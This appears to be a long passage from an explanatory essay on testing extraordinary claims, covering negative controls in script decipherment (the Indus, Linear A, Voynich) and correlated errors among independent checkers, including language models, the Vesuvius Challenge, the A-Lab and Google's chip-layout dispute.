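| 4 | 1.2 | 73 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 440 |
| 10 | none | no amount is enough |

Picture meanings and synonyms give a translator the same kind of freedom. A sign that looks like a fish might stand for a fish, for swimming or for food, and each of these has several words. Suppose a translator has 16 options for each of 150 signs. If they pick one word per sign and use it everywhere, the key holds 150 × 4 = 600 bits. If one random string of words in eight would pass as somebody's name and title, each seal supplies 3 bits of constraint, and about 200 different seals would be enough. But if the translator can also pick the best of eight readings for each seal, that choice cancels the 3 bits, and even thousands of seals would not be enough.

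The formula also assumes that there is a message to find. In 2024, a writer using the name yajnadevam treated the Indus inscriptions as a cryptogram of Shannon's kind and claimed they were in grammatical Sanskrit (*A cryptanalytic decipherment of the Indus script*). *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment* (Raghavendra, 2026) applied yajnadevam's version of the unicity calculation to an invented sign system that encodes no language. By that calculation, 627 signs were enough for a unique reading. The invented texts had 13,717, nearly 22 times as many, so they too passed the test.

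### An invented script that reads as three languages

The invented system, called SIGIL, imitates the seals of an imaginary administration. Its signs stand for gods, guilds, ranks, goods and quantities. One text has signs for the god Tortoise-Flood, the potters' guild and grain, followed by a single tally mark and a closing emblem. It records one measure of grain for a potter. The texts have meanings, but no sign represents a sound and no text records a sentence.

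Raghavendra then tried to decipher 3,000 of these texts as English, Sanskrit and Tamil. The program gave each sign one letter, allowed several signs to share a letter, and searched for the assignment that let the most texts split completely into dictionary words. It found such an assignment for all three languages. In the English decipherment, for example, it read the seal of the god Ibex-Flood, which has a single sign, as the word "I".

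| Share of texts that split into dictionary words | English | Sanskrit | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts used in the search | 83.0% | 88.1% | 67.7% |
| New texts, with letters chosen from other texts | 74.2% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| Scrambled texts, with the letters from the first row | 72.3% | 86.0% | 47.3% |
| Random letters | 6.5% | 5.8% | 9.5% |

All the figures in the first row are false acceptances, since none of these languages is present. They far exceed the random rates because the program had searched for letters that produced words. Scores fell on new texts, which are a harder test, but most of the new texts still came out as English or Sanskrit words.

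Even the test on new texts stopped being informative when the program could insert a short *a* after Sanskrit consonants and use a wider range of word endings. It could then read 97.1% of the original texts and 93.2% of the new ones, and 93% on unseen inscriptions would sound convincing in a report of a decipherment. The instability of the keys showed that the reading was spurious. Raghavendra repeated the search on six resampled sets of texts, and pairs of the resulting keys agreed on only 9.3% of the signs on average, although each key could read more than 93% of the texts. Someone who had found the real values of the common signs should get most of them again from a different sample.

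The experiment shows that a high share of dictionary words is no evidence for a reading until someone has compared it with the share that the same search finds in nonsense. It doesn't show that the Sanskrit reading is wrong or that the Indus signs are not writing, because SIGIL is one artificial system, which Raghavendra designed with the published Indus statistics in mind, and the search is a reconstruction. Yajnadevam's published code left many of its steps unspecified.

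### The Indus claim of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced on X that he and a collaborator could read nearly two thirds of the Indus inscriptions with the help of Claude. According to National Geographic's *Can AI Crack the Code to the Indus Script?* (2026), Raj first asked Claude to decipher the script. Claude replied that this was impossible without a counterpart to the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same decree in Egyptian and Greek. Raj remembered that Linear B had been deciphered without one, and asked how.

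Linear B turned out to record Greek, which scholars already knew well, but nobody knows what language the Indus people spoke, so Raj and his collaborator had to assume more. They took most signs to stand for whole words and most seals to carry names and titles. They found a recurring pattern of an opener, a middle, a count and a closer. The AI then judged what each sign depicted and translated that into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, a group of languages spoken mainly in eastern and central India. Claude judged that Old Tamil personal names fitted the seals best. As a control, the researchers scrambled the signs within the seals and tested each language again.

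They say they have deciphered 150 signs, which account for 86% of legible sign occurrences. That figure measures how common the signs are, not whether the readings are right. A few signs account for most of the writing on the seals, and in an earlier count that Raghavendra cites, 69 signs make up 80% of it. Anyone who assigned meanings to the 150 most common signs, even at random, would reach a similar percentage.

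### What scrambling rules out

Scrambling the signs is a negative control. If a method reads scrambled seals as easily as genuine ones, its readings do not depend on the order of the signs, but readings of sentences or titles should. The Sanskrit reading of SIGIL fails this test badly, because the same letters could be used to read 88.1% of the original texts and 86.0% of the scrambled ones.

Passing the test is less impressive because the order of Indus signs is not random. In *How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?*, Nair (2026) measured how uncertain the next sign is when the present one is known. The uncertainty was 3.23 bits for the real inscriptions and averaged 4.61 bits after shuffling, and all 1,000 shuffled versions were less predictable than the original. Any method that looks for an opener, a count and a closer will therefore do worse on scrambled seals, whatever words it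 assigns to the signs. Scrambling would also destroy the fixed pattern of letters and digits on car number plates, which are not sentences in Tamil or any other language.

Nair also compared the inscriptions with two computer models of non-linguistic signs, one imitating heraldry and the other administrative codes. Neither matched all four features that Nair measured. This is weak evidence for language, since other kinds of emblem system might match all four, and Nair does not present it as proof.

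If researchers running a scrambling test choose the meanings of the signs to suit the real seals and then try the same meanings on scrambled seals, the real seals have an advantage even when every meaning is wrong. A fair test would repeat the whole search on the scrambled seals, with the same freedom to pick meanings and the same effort.

For a claim based on pictures, a better control would keep the order of the signs but swap their identities. Every fish would become a jar throughout the corpus, every jar a wheel, and so on. This would preserve the openers, counts and closers and break only the connection between the pictures and their meanings. If Tamil names still fitted the seals just as well, the pictures would have contributed nothing to the reading.

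### What only a wrong language can reveal

Scrambling cannot show whether the same seals would be just as readable in an unrelated language. Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, suspected that someone could game the system by choosing "picture-friendly" names, and tried Japanese. According to National Geographic, Raj's code could also read the same seal in Japanese, and Garlapati concluded that nobody had cracked the script.

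The objection is serious. No one thinks that the Indus people wrote Japanese, so the Japanese reading of a seal shows that the method can accept a wrong answer. One seal doesn't show how often this happens. If Tamil fitted 60% of all seals, the comparison would favour Tamil with Japanese at 20%, but with Japanese also at 60% the fit would be no evidence for Tamil.

When three languages are compared, one has to come first even if all three are wrong. Raj's argument for Tamil, that "Sanskrit and Munda fall short", therefore doesn't show that Tamil is right. In Raghavendra's experiment, Sanskrit came out 20 percentage points ahead of Tamil on signs that recorded neither language. A language can be easier to fit because of the length of its words, the number of sounds it uses or the size of its dictionary. Raghavendra's Sanskrit dictionary had about 165,000 entries and the Tamil one about 51,000.

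A convincing test would therefore include many languages that cannot be right, such as Finnish, Quechua and Zulu as well as Japanese, with equally long lists of names and equal effort for each. If Tamil had no built-in advantage, its chance of beating 19 impossible languages by luck would be one in 20. Researchers could check for such an advantage by running all 20 languages on SIGIL or on seals with exchanged signs.

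Using Claude as the judge adds another difficulty, because its training data probably includes decades of scholarly arguments that the script records an early language of the Dravidian family, which includes Tamil. One well-known argument relies on the fish sign, since the Dravidian words for "fish" and "star" sound alike. Claude's preference for Tamil might therefore repeat these arguments instead of adding evidence. Someone could test this by giving Claude the candidate names and sign patterns without identifying the script or languages.

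### Linear A and the Voynich manuscript

Linear A, the script of Minoan Crete, gives a translator less freedom in one respect, because many of its signs also occur in Linear B and scholars have a good idea how they sounded. *A Systematic Review of Computational Approaches to Deciphering Bronze Age Aegean and Cypriot Scripts* (Braović, Krstinić and colleagues, 2024) sorts decipherment problems by whether the language, the signs or both are unknown. With Linear A, the main unknown is the language.

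In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, claimed that the language of Linear A was an extinct relative of Hebrew. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), whose author knows Di Mino socially, reports that Claude Code, a programming tool, wrote the scripts that searched and cross-referenced the inscriptions. Di Mino proposed sounds for 40 signs, including 13 that had none before, and English translations of 408 words. Linguists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the work, a nine-page draft.

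The central step concerned a word at the start of a formula that recurs at five sanctuaries. Scholars knew the sound of every sign in the word except number 301. Di Mino read that sign as "na", which made the word resemble a Semitic root meaning "to dwell". Because Di Mino chose this reading to make sense of the word, the word cannot count as evidence for it. Evidence would have to come from other words with the same sign. The same inscription also contains a different sign that scholars already read as "na". This needs explaining, but it does not refute the proposal, because Linear B has a few pairs of signs with similar sounds.

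Semitic roots are easy to find by accident. They usually consist of three consonants, and the vowels between them vary. Suppose the script distinguishes 12 consonants, which gives 12³ = 1,728 possible combinations of three. If a dictionary lists 1,500 roots and each is equally likely to be any of these combinations, a meaningless string of three consonants would match at least one root 58% of the time. Real roots are less evenly spread, which lowers the figure, but also consulting Akkadian and Phoenician raises it again.

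The obvious negative control is to reassign the known sounds at random among the signs, repeat the search for Semitic words, and compare the number of chance matches with the 408. Di Mino also says that the findings establish the unknown sounds of five Linear B signs. That claim is easier to check, because the new values should produce good Greek words and names in Linear B tablets if they are correct. The evidence reported so far does not prove the Linear A reading.

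The Voynich manuscript, a fifteenth-century book in a script found nowhere else, shows how an excellent result on a positive control can mislead. In January 2018 Bradley Hauer and Greg Kondrak of the University of Alberta made headlines with computer evidence that its language was Hebrew. They had developed a program to recognise the language of an enciphered text, and it ranked Hebrew first for the manuscript. In tests on samples from 380 languages, the program was right up to 97% of the time.

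Each of those test samples was in one of the 380 languages, and the researchers had enciphered it in the way the program expected. The 97% therefore measures only how well the program chooses when the right answer is on its list. The program would still name a best match for a text in some other language, in another kind of cipher or in no language at all, but the test included no such texts.

To turn the text into Hebrew words, Hauer and Kondrak also assumed that the writer had left out the vowels and put each word's letters in alphabetical order. More than 80% of the words in the opening pages then matched a Hebrew dictionary. But these assumptions let a reader turn the same letters into many different words. In English, *pst* could stand for "stop", "post", "past", "step", "tapes" or "upset". After some spelling corrections, Google Translate turned the first line into a sentence about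 a woman making recommendations to a priest. This is not strong evidence either, because translation software is built to produce fluent sentences. Specialists were mostly unpersuaded, and Hauer and Kondrak had themselves acknowledged that the freedom of anagrams might explain the result.

### Methods that have read known scripts

Some programs have passed more demanding positive controls. In 2019 Jiaming Luo, Yuan Cao and Regina Barzilay tested one on Linear B and on Ugaritic, an ancient script whose language is related to Hebrew. They treated each language as undeciphered and gave the program words from it and from a known relative. The program had to match the words by finding regular correspondences between signs and sounds, like those that develop as related languages diverge.

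Language Log's *Toward the decipherment of Harappan*, which reproduces an account by the journalist Alizeh Kohari, reports that the program translated 67.3% of Linear B's words into Greek, but that figure covers only words with a known Greek relative. The result is still strong, since a random choice among hundreds of Greek words would almost never be right. However, the program had to be given Greek as the related language, and identifying that language was the hardest part of the original decipherment.

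A later program from Luo's group dealt with that problem by measuring how closely a lost language resembles various known ones. The team tried it on Iberian, an ancient language of Spain that scholars once linked to Basque. The results indicated that the languages were too different to be related, which agrees with recent scholarship. A program that can reject a popular candidate is more useful than one that always returns the best match on a list. Luo told Kohari that such a system should propose candidates for experts to examine, not decipher a language by itself.

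Filling gaps in damaged inscriptions is easier to test, because researchers can make the gaps themselves. Ithaca, a network that Google DeepMind built with historians in 2022, learned from more than 78,000 ancient Greek inscriptions. The team hid up to ten letters in texts whose wording they knew and had Ithaca fill them in. Its first suggestion was right 62% of the time. Historians were right 25% of the time working alone and 72% when they could see Ithaca's suggestions.

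The last figure matters for automation bias because it is higher than the roughly 62% the historians would have scored by accepting every first suggestion. They must therefore have rejected wrong suggestions more often than right ones. They had grounds for choosing because they could read Greek and knew the formulas used in such inscriptions. The non-specialists who judged answers about law and surgery in the earlier experiments had no comparable knowledge and did no better than if they had always deferred.

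Aeneas, a successor released in 2025, does the same for Latin after training on about 177,000 inscriptions. For gaps of up to ten letters, its first 20 suggestions included the right restoration 73% of the time, or 58% when it was not given the length of the gap. This is a looser measure than the one used for Ithaca, so the figures do not show which network is better.

Artificial gaps are also easier to fill than real ones. Researchers can hide letters only where the text survives or editors are confident of it, but weather and reuse of the stone may have removed whole lines. Many inscriptions repeat standard phrases, which are easy to restore, but historians usually care most about the names and events that are not standard. A system that scores 62% on hidden letters may do considerably worse on the gaps historians care about.

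### Why success on a known script may not transfer

A positive control is informative only if the known case is about as hard as the unknown one. According to Language Log's *Undeciphered writing systems* (2026), the Tulane anthropologist Marc Zender lists five things that a decipherment needs: knowledge of what kind of script it is, enough text, a known or reconstructible language, familiarity with the culture, and a decisive clue such as a bilingual inscription. The Indus script has few or none of these, whereas Greek and Latin inscriptions have nearly all of them. So do the carbonised Herculaneum scrolls, which are difficult because nobody can unroll them.

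The largest difference is the language. Luo's first program had a list of Greek words to match against, but Kohari points out that a model of this kind would not work for the Indus script, because its related languages are unknown.

The amount of text relative to the number of signs also matters. A syllabic script such as Linear B has fewer than 100 basic signs for sounds, and each appears many times. The largest Indus database that Kohari mentions has 19,616 sign occurrences spread over 707 signs, an average of 28 each, but the distribution is very uneven. In the 1,916 different inscriptions that Nair analysed, 194 of the 584 signs occurred only once. A translator can give such a sign any meaning that fits its inscription, because no other inscription can contradict it.

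Testing a language model on a known decipherment raises a further problem, data leakage. Claude's training data almost certainly includes accounts of Michael Ventris's decipherment of Linear B, so asking Claude to repeat the work would test its memory as much as its method. Luo's program did not have this advantage, since it learned only from the word lists that the researchers supplied. A fair test for a language model needs a script it cannot have seen. For example, an outsider could write real texts from a little-known language in newly invented signs and keep the key secret until the model had given its final reading.

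The outsider could also make the test as hard as the real problem. To imitate the Indus script, the texts should be about five signs long, draw on several hundred different signs and give no hint of the language. The collection should be no larger than the Indus collection. Some sets should contain SIGIL-like emblems instead of language, and the model's users should not know which. If a method correctly read the texts that record language and reported failure on the emblems, its Indus readings would be worth considering. They would not be if the method failed this test, even if it could read Linear B with Greek for comparison.

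## Independent repetition and shared errors

When researchers cannot fairly test a method on problems with known answers, they can still have others repeat the work. If several people or programs reach the same answer independently, a slip or a lucky run is unlikely to explain it. But repetition catches only mistakes that differ from one attempt to the next. People who start from the same faulty data or make the same wrong assumption can all reach the same wrong answer.

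### How a shared blind spot limits repetition

Suppose five checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, so that one checker missing an error doesn't change the chance that the others miss it, all five miss 0.2⁵ of errors, or about 0.03%. Now suppose that half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot that all five share. Each checker still misses 20% of errors, but all five miss the same 10%, about 300 times as many as before. When checkers tend to make mistakes on the same cases, their errors are correlated, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

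In general, suppose each checker misses a share *m* of errors, a share *b* of all errors lies in the common blind spot, and the other misses are independent. The probability that *n* checkers all miss an error is then

*b* + (1 − *b*)((*m* − *b*)/(1 − *b*))ⁿ

Adding checkers shrinks the second term towards zero but does nothing to the first.

| Number of checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if half of each one's misses are shared |
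|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

Adding one checker of a different kind can help more than adding a hundred of the same kind. A sixth checker who missed half of all errors but did not share the blind spot would cut the 10% to 5%.

Shared blind spots do the most harm when few claims are true. In the earlier example, 950 of 1,000 striking claims were false. If a claim had to pass all five checkers, independent checkers would accept fewer than one false claim on average, while checkers with the shared blind spot would accept 95. Even if the checkers with the blind spot also accepted all 50 true claims, about two thirds of the claims they accepted would be false.

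Researchers can test whether two checkers share a blind spot by planting errors and counting how many both miss. If each checker misses 20% of the errors independently, both should miss the same error about 4% of the time, so an overlap of 11% would suggest a shared blind spot.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers once hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. This required the versions to fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in an experiment published in 1986. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately, and the researchers ran every program on a million random inputs.

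Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures would have produced about 130 such cases. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Some students had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused errors on the same difficult inputs, such as points lying almost in a straight line. Working separately did not prevent these overlapping errors, because some parts of the problem were harder for everyone.

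Voting still helped. Based on the published counts, a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would fail on about 37 of the million inputs, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have been right to use three versions but would have underestimated their combined failure rate more than thirtyfold.

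Supporters of the approach objected that the students had not used industry's careful development methods, which might have removed some of the shared faults. The exact figures may well not apply to professional software. But after the experiment, anyone who multiplies failure rates together as if they were independent needs to justify that assumption.

### Language models as checkers

A developer can ask five language models to check an answer in seconds, but the models have learned from much of the same text by similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

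Some of the models' agreement on answers marked wrong may come from questions with one tempting wrong option, or from mistakes in the answer key. If most models choose the tempting option, a vote among them will still give the wrong answer. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the more accurate models also tended to share errors across companies. Choosing the most accurate models as checkers therefore means fewer errors from each, but the remaining errors may overlap more.

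Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that more capable models made more similar mistakes. When they used models as judges, the judges gave higher scores to models that were similar to themselves. A developer who asks a second model to check an answer may therefore get a lenient judgment if the two models are similar, even if they have different names.

Checkers can also lose their independence by seeing each other's work. Programmers often give a language model the notes from a static analyser, a program that looks for faults in code without running it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models treat false notes. They took 916 pairs of functions, each made up of a function with a known security flaw and its repaired version, and changed only the analyser's notes.

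True notes hardly improved the models' accuracy. False notes that a missing safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by 11 percentage points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. False notes that a repaired function still lacked the check never significantly lowered accuracy, and often raised it because the model searched for the check and found it.

This resembles the human errors of omission described at the start. All the functions were in C or C++, and the models saw each one in isolation, so the size of the effect may differ in whole programs.

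Many more flaws can get past two checks when one relies on the other. Suppose an analyser wrongly reports 20% of flaws as safe, and a model working alone would also miss 20%. If they worked independently, 4% of flaws would get past both. If the model accepts half of the analyser's false reports without checking them, and checks the rest independently, the figure rises to 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 12%.

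Instructions did not reliably solve the problem. The most promising one, which presented assurances as claims to verify, worked in early tests but failed on new functions. Liu and Gao had more success when they had the model check each note against the code in a separate step and then showed it which ones had failed. On 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy when the assurances were false by 12 points. A second model gained about half as much, a gain that could have been due to chance.

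### Reading a sealed scroll

The Vesuvius Challenge, a competition to read scrolls that nobody can unroll, combined many imperfect checks and reached a result that later held up. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library at Herculaneum into lumps of carbon. In March 2023 the computer scientist Brent Seales and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross released X-ray scans of some of the scrolls and offered prizes for reading them. The organisers' staff traced the crumpled layers of papyrus in the scans and flattened them digitally, and contestants trained neural networks to find the ink. The ink was hard to find because it and the papyrus are both mostly carbon and look almost alike in X-rays.

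A network that filled gaps with typical detail, as some image-reconstruction networks do, could have drawn convincing Greek letters that were never there. The contestants' networks avoided this by processing a tiny area at a time. The Vesuvius Challenge (2024) explains that these networks had learned nothing about Greek letters or language and only detected spots of ink. The winners' main network processed squares 64 pixels wide, about half a millimetre on that scan and much smaller than a letter. Letters appeared only when a computer combined thousands of its ink predictions, so the network could not complete a partly visible letter.

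People's knowledge of letters could still influence the results through the training labels. Nobody had a photograph of the ink inside a sealed scroll, so contestants had to mark where they thought it was. Luke Farritor, an American student, began with a cracked texture that another contestant, Casey Handmer, had noticed by eye in the scans. Youssef Nader, a doctoral student in Berlin, began with networks trained on broken-off fragments, where photographs do show the ink. He then marked what looked like letters in the output, retrained the network on those marks and repeated the process.

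If someone marks an imaginary letter and the network memorises it, the next output will show that letter more clearly. The usual protection is to leave an area out of the training labels and see whether letters appear there too. For the final prize, Farritor, Nader and their new teammate Julian Schilliger varied which areas they left out, tried several window sizes and got similar results from three network architectures.

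Farritor found the first word, *porphyras* ("purple"), in August 2023. Papyrologists (specialists in texts on papyrus) examined his image separately and all marked the same 13 letters, though with varying confidence. The Vesuvius Challenge's *First word discovered in unopened Herculaneum scroll by 21yo computer science student* (2023) says that Nader found the same word independently, but also that he had seen Farritor's early results and chose the same area because of them. This was therefore not a blind repetition, though the agreement still has some value because the two had started from different evidence of ink.

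### What the rival teams shared

The main prize required four passages of 140 characters, with at least 85% of the characters readable. Most of the organisers had estimated the chance of success at below 30%. The winning entry met the target and added 11 more columns, for a total of over 2,000 characters. The judges used several checks, each of which left something untested.

| Check | Error it could catch | What it shared with the result |
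|---|---|---|
| Three network architectures | A quirk of one design | The scan, the flattened surfaces and the team's own judgment of where ink was |
| Images from rival teams | A mistake or fraud by one team | The scan, the flattened surfaces and much published code |
| Organisers rerunning the code | An image that the code did not produce | The whole method and its data |
| Papyrologists reading separately | Letters that one reader imagined | The images and a training in Greek |

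The papyrologists also did not know whose entry they were reading, which protected the choice of winner from favouritism. Each of them recovered more text from the winning entry than from any other. But blinding would not have exposed a false letter that appeared in every team's image.

The Vesuvius Challenge said the competing teams' images were extremely similar, but its rules had encouraged the similarity. To win the smaller prizes along the way, contestants had to publish their code or research, and others built on it. This helped the competition succeed, but it also made the teams less independent than their separate entries suggest.

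None of these checks tested the scan or the flattening, but mistakes there would probably have broken up the text. If the traced surface had jumped from one layer of papyrus to the next, a line would have stopped making sense partway along. Instead, the readers found connected Greek prose, from a work that nobody had seen before, on whether scarce foods give more pleasure than plentiful ones. The networks could not have produced that argument themselves, because they saw only half a millimetre at a time.

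Scholars reading Greek can fill in a few doubtful letters from the sense of a passage, but they have far less freedom than someone interpreting the Indus script, because Greek letters have fixed values. The coherence of the text is therefore stronger evidence than the agreement between the networks.

### A second scan of the same scroll

The shared scan remained the obvious gap in the independent checks until researchers scanned the scroll again. In June 2026 Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues reported new scans from a particle accelerator in Grenoble in *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus*. The scan of the prize-winning scroll, PHerc. Paris 4, recorded details down to 2.4 thousandths of a millimetre, compared with 7.9 in the scan the contestants had used. At this resolution a person can see the ink without a network's help, as bright deposits on the papyrus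 10 to 20 thousandths of a millimetre thick.

The team mapped these deposits in three dimensions and projected them onto the flattened surface, where they formed the same text. The Vesuvius Challenge's *We read an entire scroll* (2026) calls the match one-to-one. The preprint shows the match in side-by-side images but gives no letter-by-letter error rate.

The new map depended partly on the old methods. To make the training labels, an expert picked out points of visible ink, and a network scored every other point by how closely it resembled them. The team then multiplied each score by that of a second detector, which had been trained partly on people's ink markings on flattened surfaces. A point counted as ink only if the product was above 0.5.

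This procedure was better at exposing invented ink than missed ink. If the older approach had invented a stroke, the second detector might score it 0.9, but its other score might be 0.1 if it did not resemble visible ink. The product, 0.09, would be low enough to remove the stroke. A real stroke that the older approach had overlooked might score 0.1 and 0.9 and be removed too, though later rounds of training might have recovered some of these strokes. For testing whether the networks had made up the text in 2023, it was better to lose real strokes than to keep invented ones.

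Many of the same people were involved, too. Nader is one of the preprint's authors, and most of the research team had first joined as contestants. The strength of the confirmation comes from the new measurement, which outsiders can examine because the team has published the data.

The preprint also reports the first complete reading of what survives of a rolled Herculaneum scroll, PHerc. 1667. The surviving text consists of the lower parts of 22 columns, apparently from a Stoic work on ethics. Most of the ink is too faint to map directly, so the reading depends on a network that the team retrained several times on its own earlier predictions. This retraining could reinforce mistakes. The researchers tested it by using labels from one column and keeping another out of the process, and writing gradually emerged in the second column as well.

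Eight papyrologists worked on the transcription. They accepted a reading only if the traced surface followed the papyrus closely, the letters looked the same in repeated runs, and they had endorsed the reading separately or agreed on it after discussion. Agreement between runs is the weakest of these conditions, because networks trained on the same labels can make the same mistake.

The Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Problems* (2026) warns that tracing one layer of a scroll by copying its neighbour can copy the neighbour's faults, so two layers that agree may share an error. The team used a tool that copies layers this way on PHerc. 1667 and spent about 25 hours correcting each of its 31 layers by hand.

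The confirmation from PHerc. Paris 4 supports the reading of PHerc. 1667 only to the extent that the ink behaves similarly in both scrolls. In *Ink Detection from Surface Topography of the Herculaneum Papyri*, Angelotti, Nicolardi and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find ink from the shape of the surface alone, using pieces of three opened papyri, and tested each network on the papyrus left out of its training. Performance varied widely between papyri. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the visible ink, the typical score was 0.82 for one papyrus and 0.48 for another. These networks used very fine maps of exposed surfaces, so the scores do not apply directly to sealed scrolls, but they are a reason to repeat the physical check on more than one scroll.

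### Four teams and a black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration had separated its analysts more strictly for the first image of a black hole, the one at the centre of the galaxy M87, which it published in April 2019. As with the Milky Way's black hole, different images could fit the incomplete measurements. In 2018 the collaboration divided its imaging experts into four teams, which worked for seven weeks without discussing their results with each other. Two teams used a decades-old method and two used newer ones with different assumptions. All four produced a ring of similar size that was brighter at the bottom.

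Separating the teams protected against one copying another's choices, a protection that was not possible in an open competition like the Vesuvius Challenge. But all four teams had the same telescope data and knew that theory predicted a ring. The collaboration therefore also tested its methods on simulated data from other shapes, including a disc with no hole, to check that they did not turn every shape into a ring.

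Like the scroll readers, the astronomers later got new measurements. In 2024 they published an image from observations made a year after the first ones, with an additional telescope in Greenland. The ring was the same size, although its brightest part had moved. The new image was better evidence against a fault in the original data than a fifth team's analysis of that data would have been.

### New materials at the A-Lab

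Repetition adds little when the same system produces a result and judges it. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, plans recipes for inorganic compounds, mixes and heats the powders with robots, and analyses the products. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) presented the system. Chemistry World reports that its creators claimed 41 new compounds from 58 attempts after the lab had run on its own for 17 days.

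To identify a product, the laboratory fired X-rays at the powder and recorded the resulting pattern, which depends on how the atoms are arranged. One program suggested which compounds were present. Another adjusted a model of those compounds until the calculated pattern fitted the measured one, and estimated how much of each the powder contained. If the target made up more than half of the product, the system counted a success and stopped.

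According to the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trained the second program on eight patterns from separately made samples of a single compound, rewarding it for improving the fit in few steps. They then tested it on three mixtures of two known powders, and it recovered roughly the right proportions. This positive control tested whether the program could measure compounds that were present, but not how often it would find a good fit for a target that was absent.

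In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined all 43 claimed products, including two that had needed human help, and concluded that none was new. The A-Lab's team had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes, but the critics found at least one problem in 35 of those.

| Problem | Number of the 36 affected |
|---|---|
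| The model fitted the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The team had fitted a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound was already in the main database of known ones | 3 |

The most common problem involved atoms of different elements that can occupy the same positions in a crystal. One target contained lead, tin, antimony and oxygen, with the tin and antimony in a fixed arrangement. Chemists had reported a compound of the same elements in the 1980s, but with the tin and antimony mixed at random. The two metals are hard to tell apart with X-rays because their atoms have almost the same number of electrons, so the ordered and mixed versions give nearly identical patterns. The critics thought the A-Lab had made the mixed version, which was already known.

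The laboratory's process was poorly suited to catching this mistake. The targets came from a database of calculated structures that contains no compounds with randomly mixed atoms. The automated analysis then looked for the predicted compound, and a good fit seemed to confirm the prediction. Leeman and colleagues argue that chemists should also check whether known compounds would explain the pattern just as well and, if so, prefer that explanation.

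Szymanski and colleagues, the A-Lab's team, replied in 2026 with a peer-reviewed *Author Correction*. They explain that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". They also removed a compound that they had mistakenly included in the training data, a case of data leakage. After reanalysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they maintain that the system was right in 36 of its 40 reported successes and that the other four are inconclusive.

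The correction drops the claim that attracted the most attention, so the critics were right about its importance. The two sides still disagree about many of the identifications. The critics' X-ray data was less precise because they had to reconstruct it from published graphs. The A-Lab's team had the original data but was checking its own work, although outside reviewers assessed the reanalysis.

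Both analyses used the same kind of measurement, so reading the patterns again may not settle the cases where ordered and mixed arrangements of atoms look alike. Chemists would need a different technique to tell them apart. The robots' ability to make compounds from a computer's recipes is a real achievement whether or not the compounds are new.

The mistake has since appeared in another company's work. Microsoft used its AI system MatterGen to propose a supposedly new compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. When researchers made it, its metal atoms were mixed rather than ordered. Juelsholt reports in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound was already known and was in MatterGen's training data. If two laboratories both proposed ordered versions of known mixed compounds, they would not confirm each other's discoveries.

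### Google's chip layouts

In 2021, Google researchers Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a neural network could arrange the large components of a chip in under six hours, with results as good as or better than those of human engineers. Outsiders had less to examine than in the A-Lab dispute, where both sides could argue over published measurements, because much of the evidence came from Google's own chips, whose designs are secret. The researchers had also trained the network on earlier Google designs before using it on new ones, a step called pre-training.

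Google released code in 2022, although outsiders could run some parts but not read them. Andrew Kahng, Chung-Kuan Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, worked out the missing parts and tested the method on public chip designs. In 2023 they reported that simulated annealing, an optimisation method from the 1980s, usually did better than Google's method, as did a commercial design tool. The chip designer Igor Markov also criticised the original paper for leaving out data and details that others would need to repeat the work.

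*Nature* added a warning to the paper in September 2023 while its editors investigated. A year later it published an addendum from Google's team and removed the warning. With the addendum, the team released a network pre-trained on 20 blocks from Google's chips and said that the company had used the method in three generations of its AI processors.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean answered the critics in November 2024, pointing out that the San Diego group had skipped pre-training, used far less computing power, stopped training too early and tested older types of chip. These are serious objections. A method that learns from earlier chips may well do badly without that training, so the 2023 comparison could not show that the full method fails. The San Diego group remained unconvinced in an updated assessment published in 2025, which used newer test designs and a stronger version of simulated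 annealing.

Google's use of the layouts in its processors is evidence that they work, since a company would not knowingly put a bad layout into an expensive chip. It is weaker evidence that they are better than the alternatives, because the public cannot see how a good conventional layout of the same blocks would have performed. Anyone can inspect the critics' tests, but they do not repeat the original experiment.

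A fair test would use public chip designs, and both sides would agree in advance on the pre-training, the computing budget and the measure of success. A third party could then run both methods. Outsiders can already use Google's trained network, but they cannot repeat its training because the 20 chip blocks used for it remain secret.
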